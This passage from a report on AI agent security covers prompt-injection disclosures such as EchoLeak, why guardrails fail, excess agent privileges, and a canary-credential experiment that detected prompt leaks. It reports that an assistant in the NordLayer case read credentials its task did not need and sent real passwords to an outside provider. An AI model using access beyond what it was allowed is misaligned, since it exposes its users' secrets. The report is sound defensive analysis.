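E × P(successful attack) × P(someone notices | successful attack) × P(disclosure | someone notices)

None of these values is known. Ten public cases might represent 20 successful attacks if half became public, or 1,000 if only 1% did. An attack like EchoLeak leaves the victim few signs, so the share that anyone notices could be low.

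Failed attacks also rarely become public. A disclosure such as EchoLeak describes an attack that got past every control. If Microsoft's classifier had stopped 999 similar emails and missed one, a report about that one would still show only that the classifier failed. Reports about link filters and sandboxes have the same limitation. These disclosures are good evidence of how a control can fail, but they can't establish whether guardrails fail more often than enforced limits.

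### How common the weaknesses are

Security consultants examine applications that haven't made the news, which could reduce this bias. David Brauchler of the security company NCC Group reported on such work at the Black Hat conference in 2025. His team surveyed "dozens of AI applications" and exploited their most common risks (Brauchler, 2025, *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*). Many developers treated guardrails as their main security control, and so let users reach other people's data (horizontal privilege escalation) or gain powers above their own (vertical privilege escalation).

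The published summary doesn't report how many applications had each flaw or how NCC Group chose the applications. If they belonged to clients who had asked for a test, they may be more or less likely to have these flaws than other companies' applications. The finding is therefore evidence that relying on guardrails is a familiar mistake among developers, but it can't be used to estimate how many make it.

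Brauchler also claims that certain architectural patterns "completely mitigate natural language injection attacks". That is too strong if it includes attacks that change only what an agent writes, because planted text can produce a false summary even in CaMeL, one of the strictest designs.

None of the sources described here gives a rate for excess privileges across companies. To calculate one, let G be the permissions that an agent holds and N the ones among them that its tasks need. The excess is

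|G \ N| / |G|

In NordLayer's case, the settings file held four kinds of credential and the assistant's task needed one, so the excess was 75%. Larger surveys would have trouble determining N, the number of permissions needed. An auditor can easily list the permissions that an agent used, but that list can include unneeded ones, such as the three other kinds of credential that this assistant read. It can also omit permissions that go unused for months but are necessary for a yearly report. The formula also counts each permission equally, although one production password can do more harm than a hundred read-only permissions.

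Oversharing is just as hard to count, because companies seldom record who should be able to open a file. Microsoft lets every Copilot customer hide selected internal sites from Copilot, and Office365ITPros recommends doing this for sensitive material. Hiding a site would keep a carelessly shared pay file out of the assistant's answer to Nadia, but she could still open the file herself. The feature suggests that such files are a familiar problem, but it doesn't show how many companies have them.

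Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing traceable links and false credentials, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Legitimate systems had no reason to use the links or credentials, so any attempt to use them meant that someone had seen a prompt. This let the researchers detect leaks without relying on companies to report their own.

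The researchers found evidence that data had leaked from at least three providers. In the largest case, someone stole about two hundred keys for Amazon's cloud service, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. The number of stolen keys is a lower bound, since a thief can copy a key without using it. Some companies that resell access to AI models could also read and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging.

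The experiment tested AI providers, not the agents' permissions, but it is relevant to NordLayer's case. The assistant in that case sent real passwords to an outside provider ten times, and the engineer could not see who read them there. A company could test its own agents the same way, by placing false passwords in files that no task requires and watching for them in prompts or login attempts.
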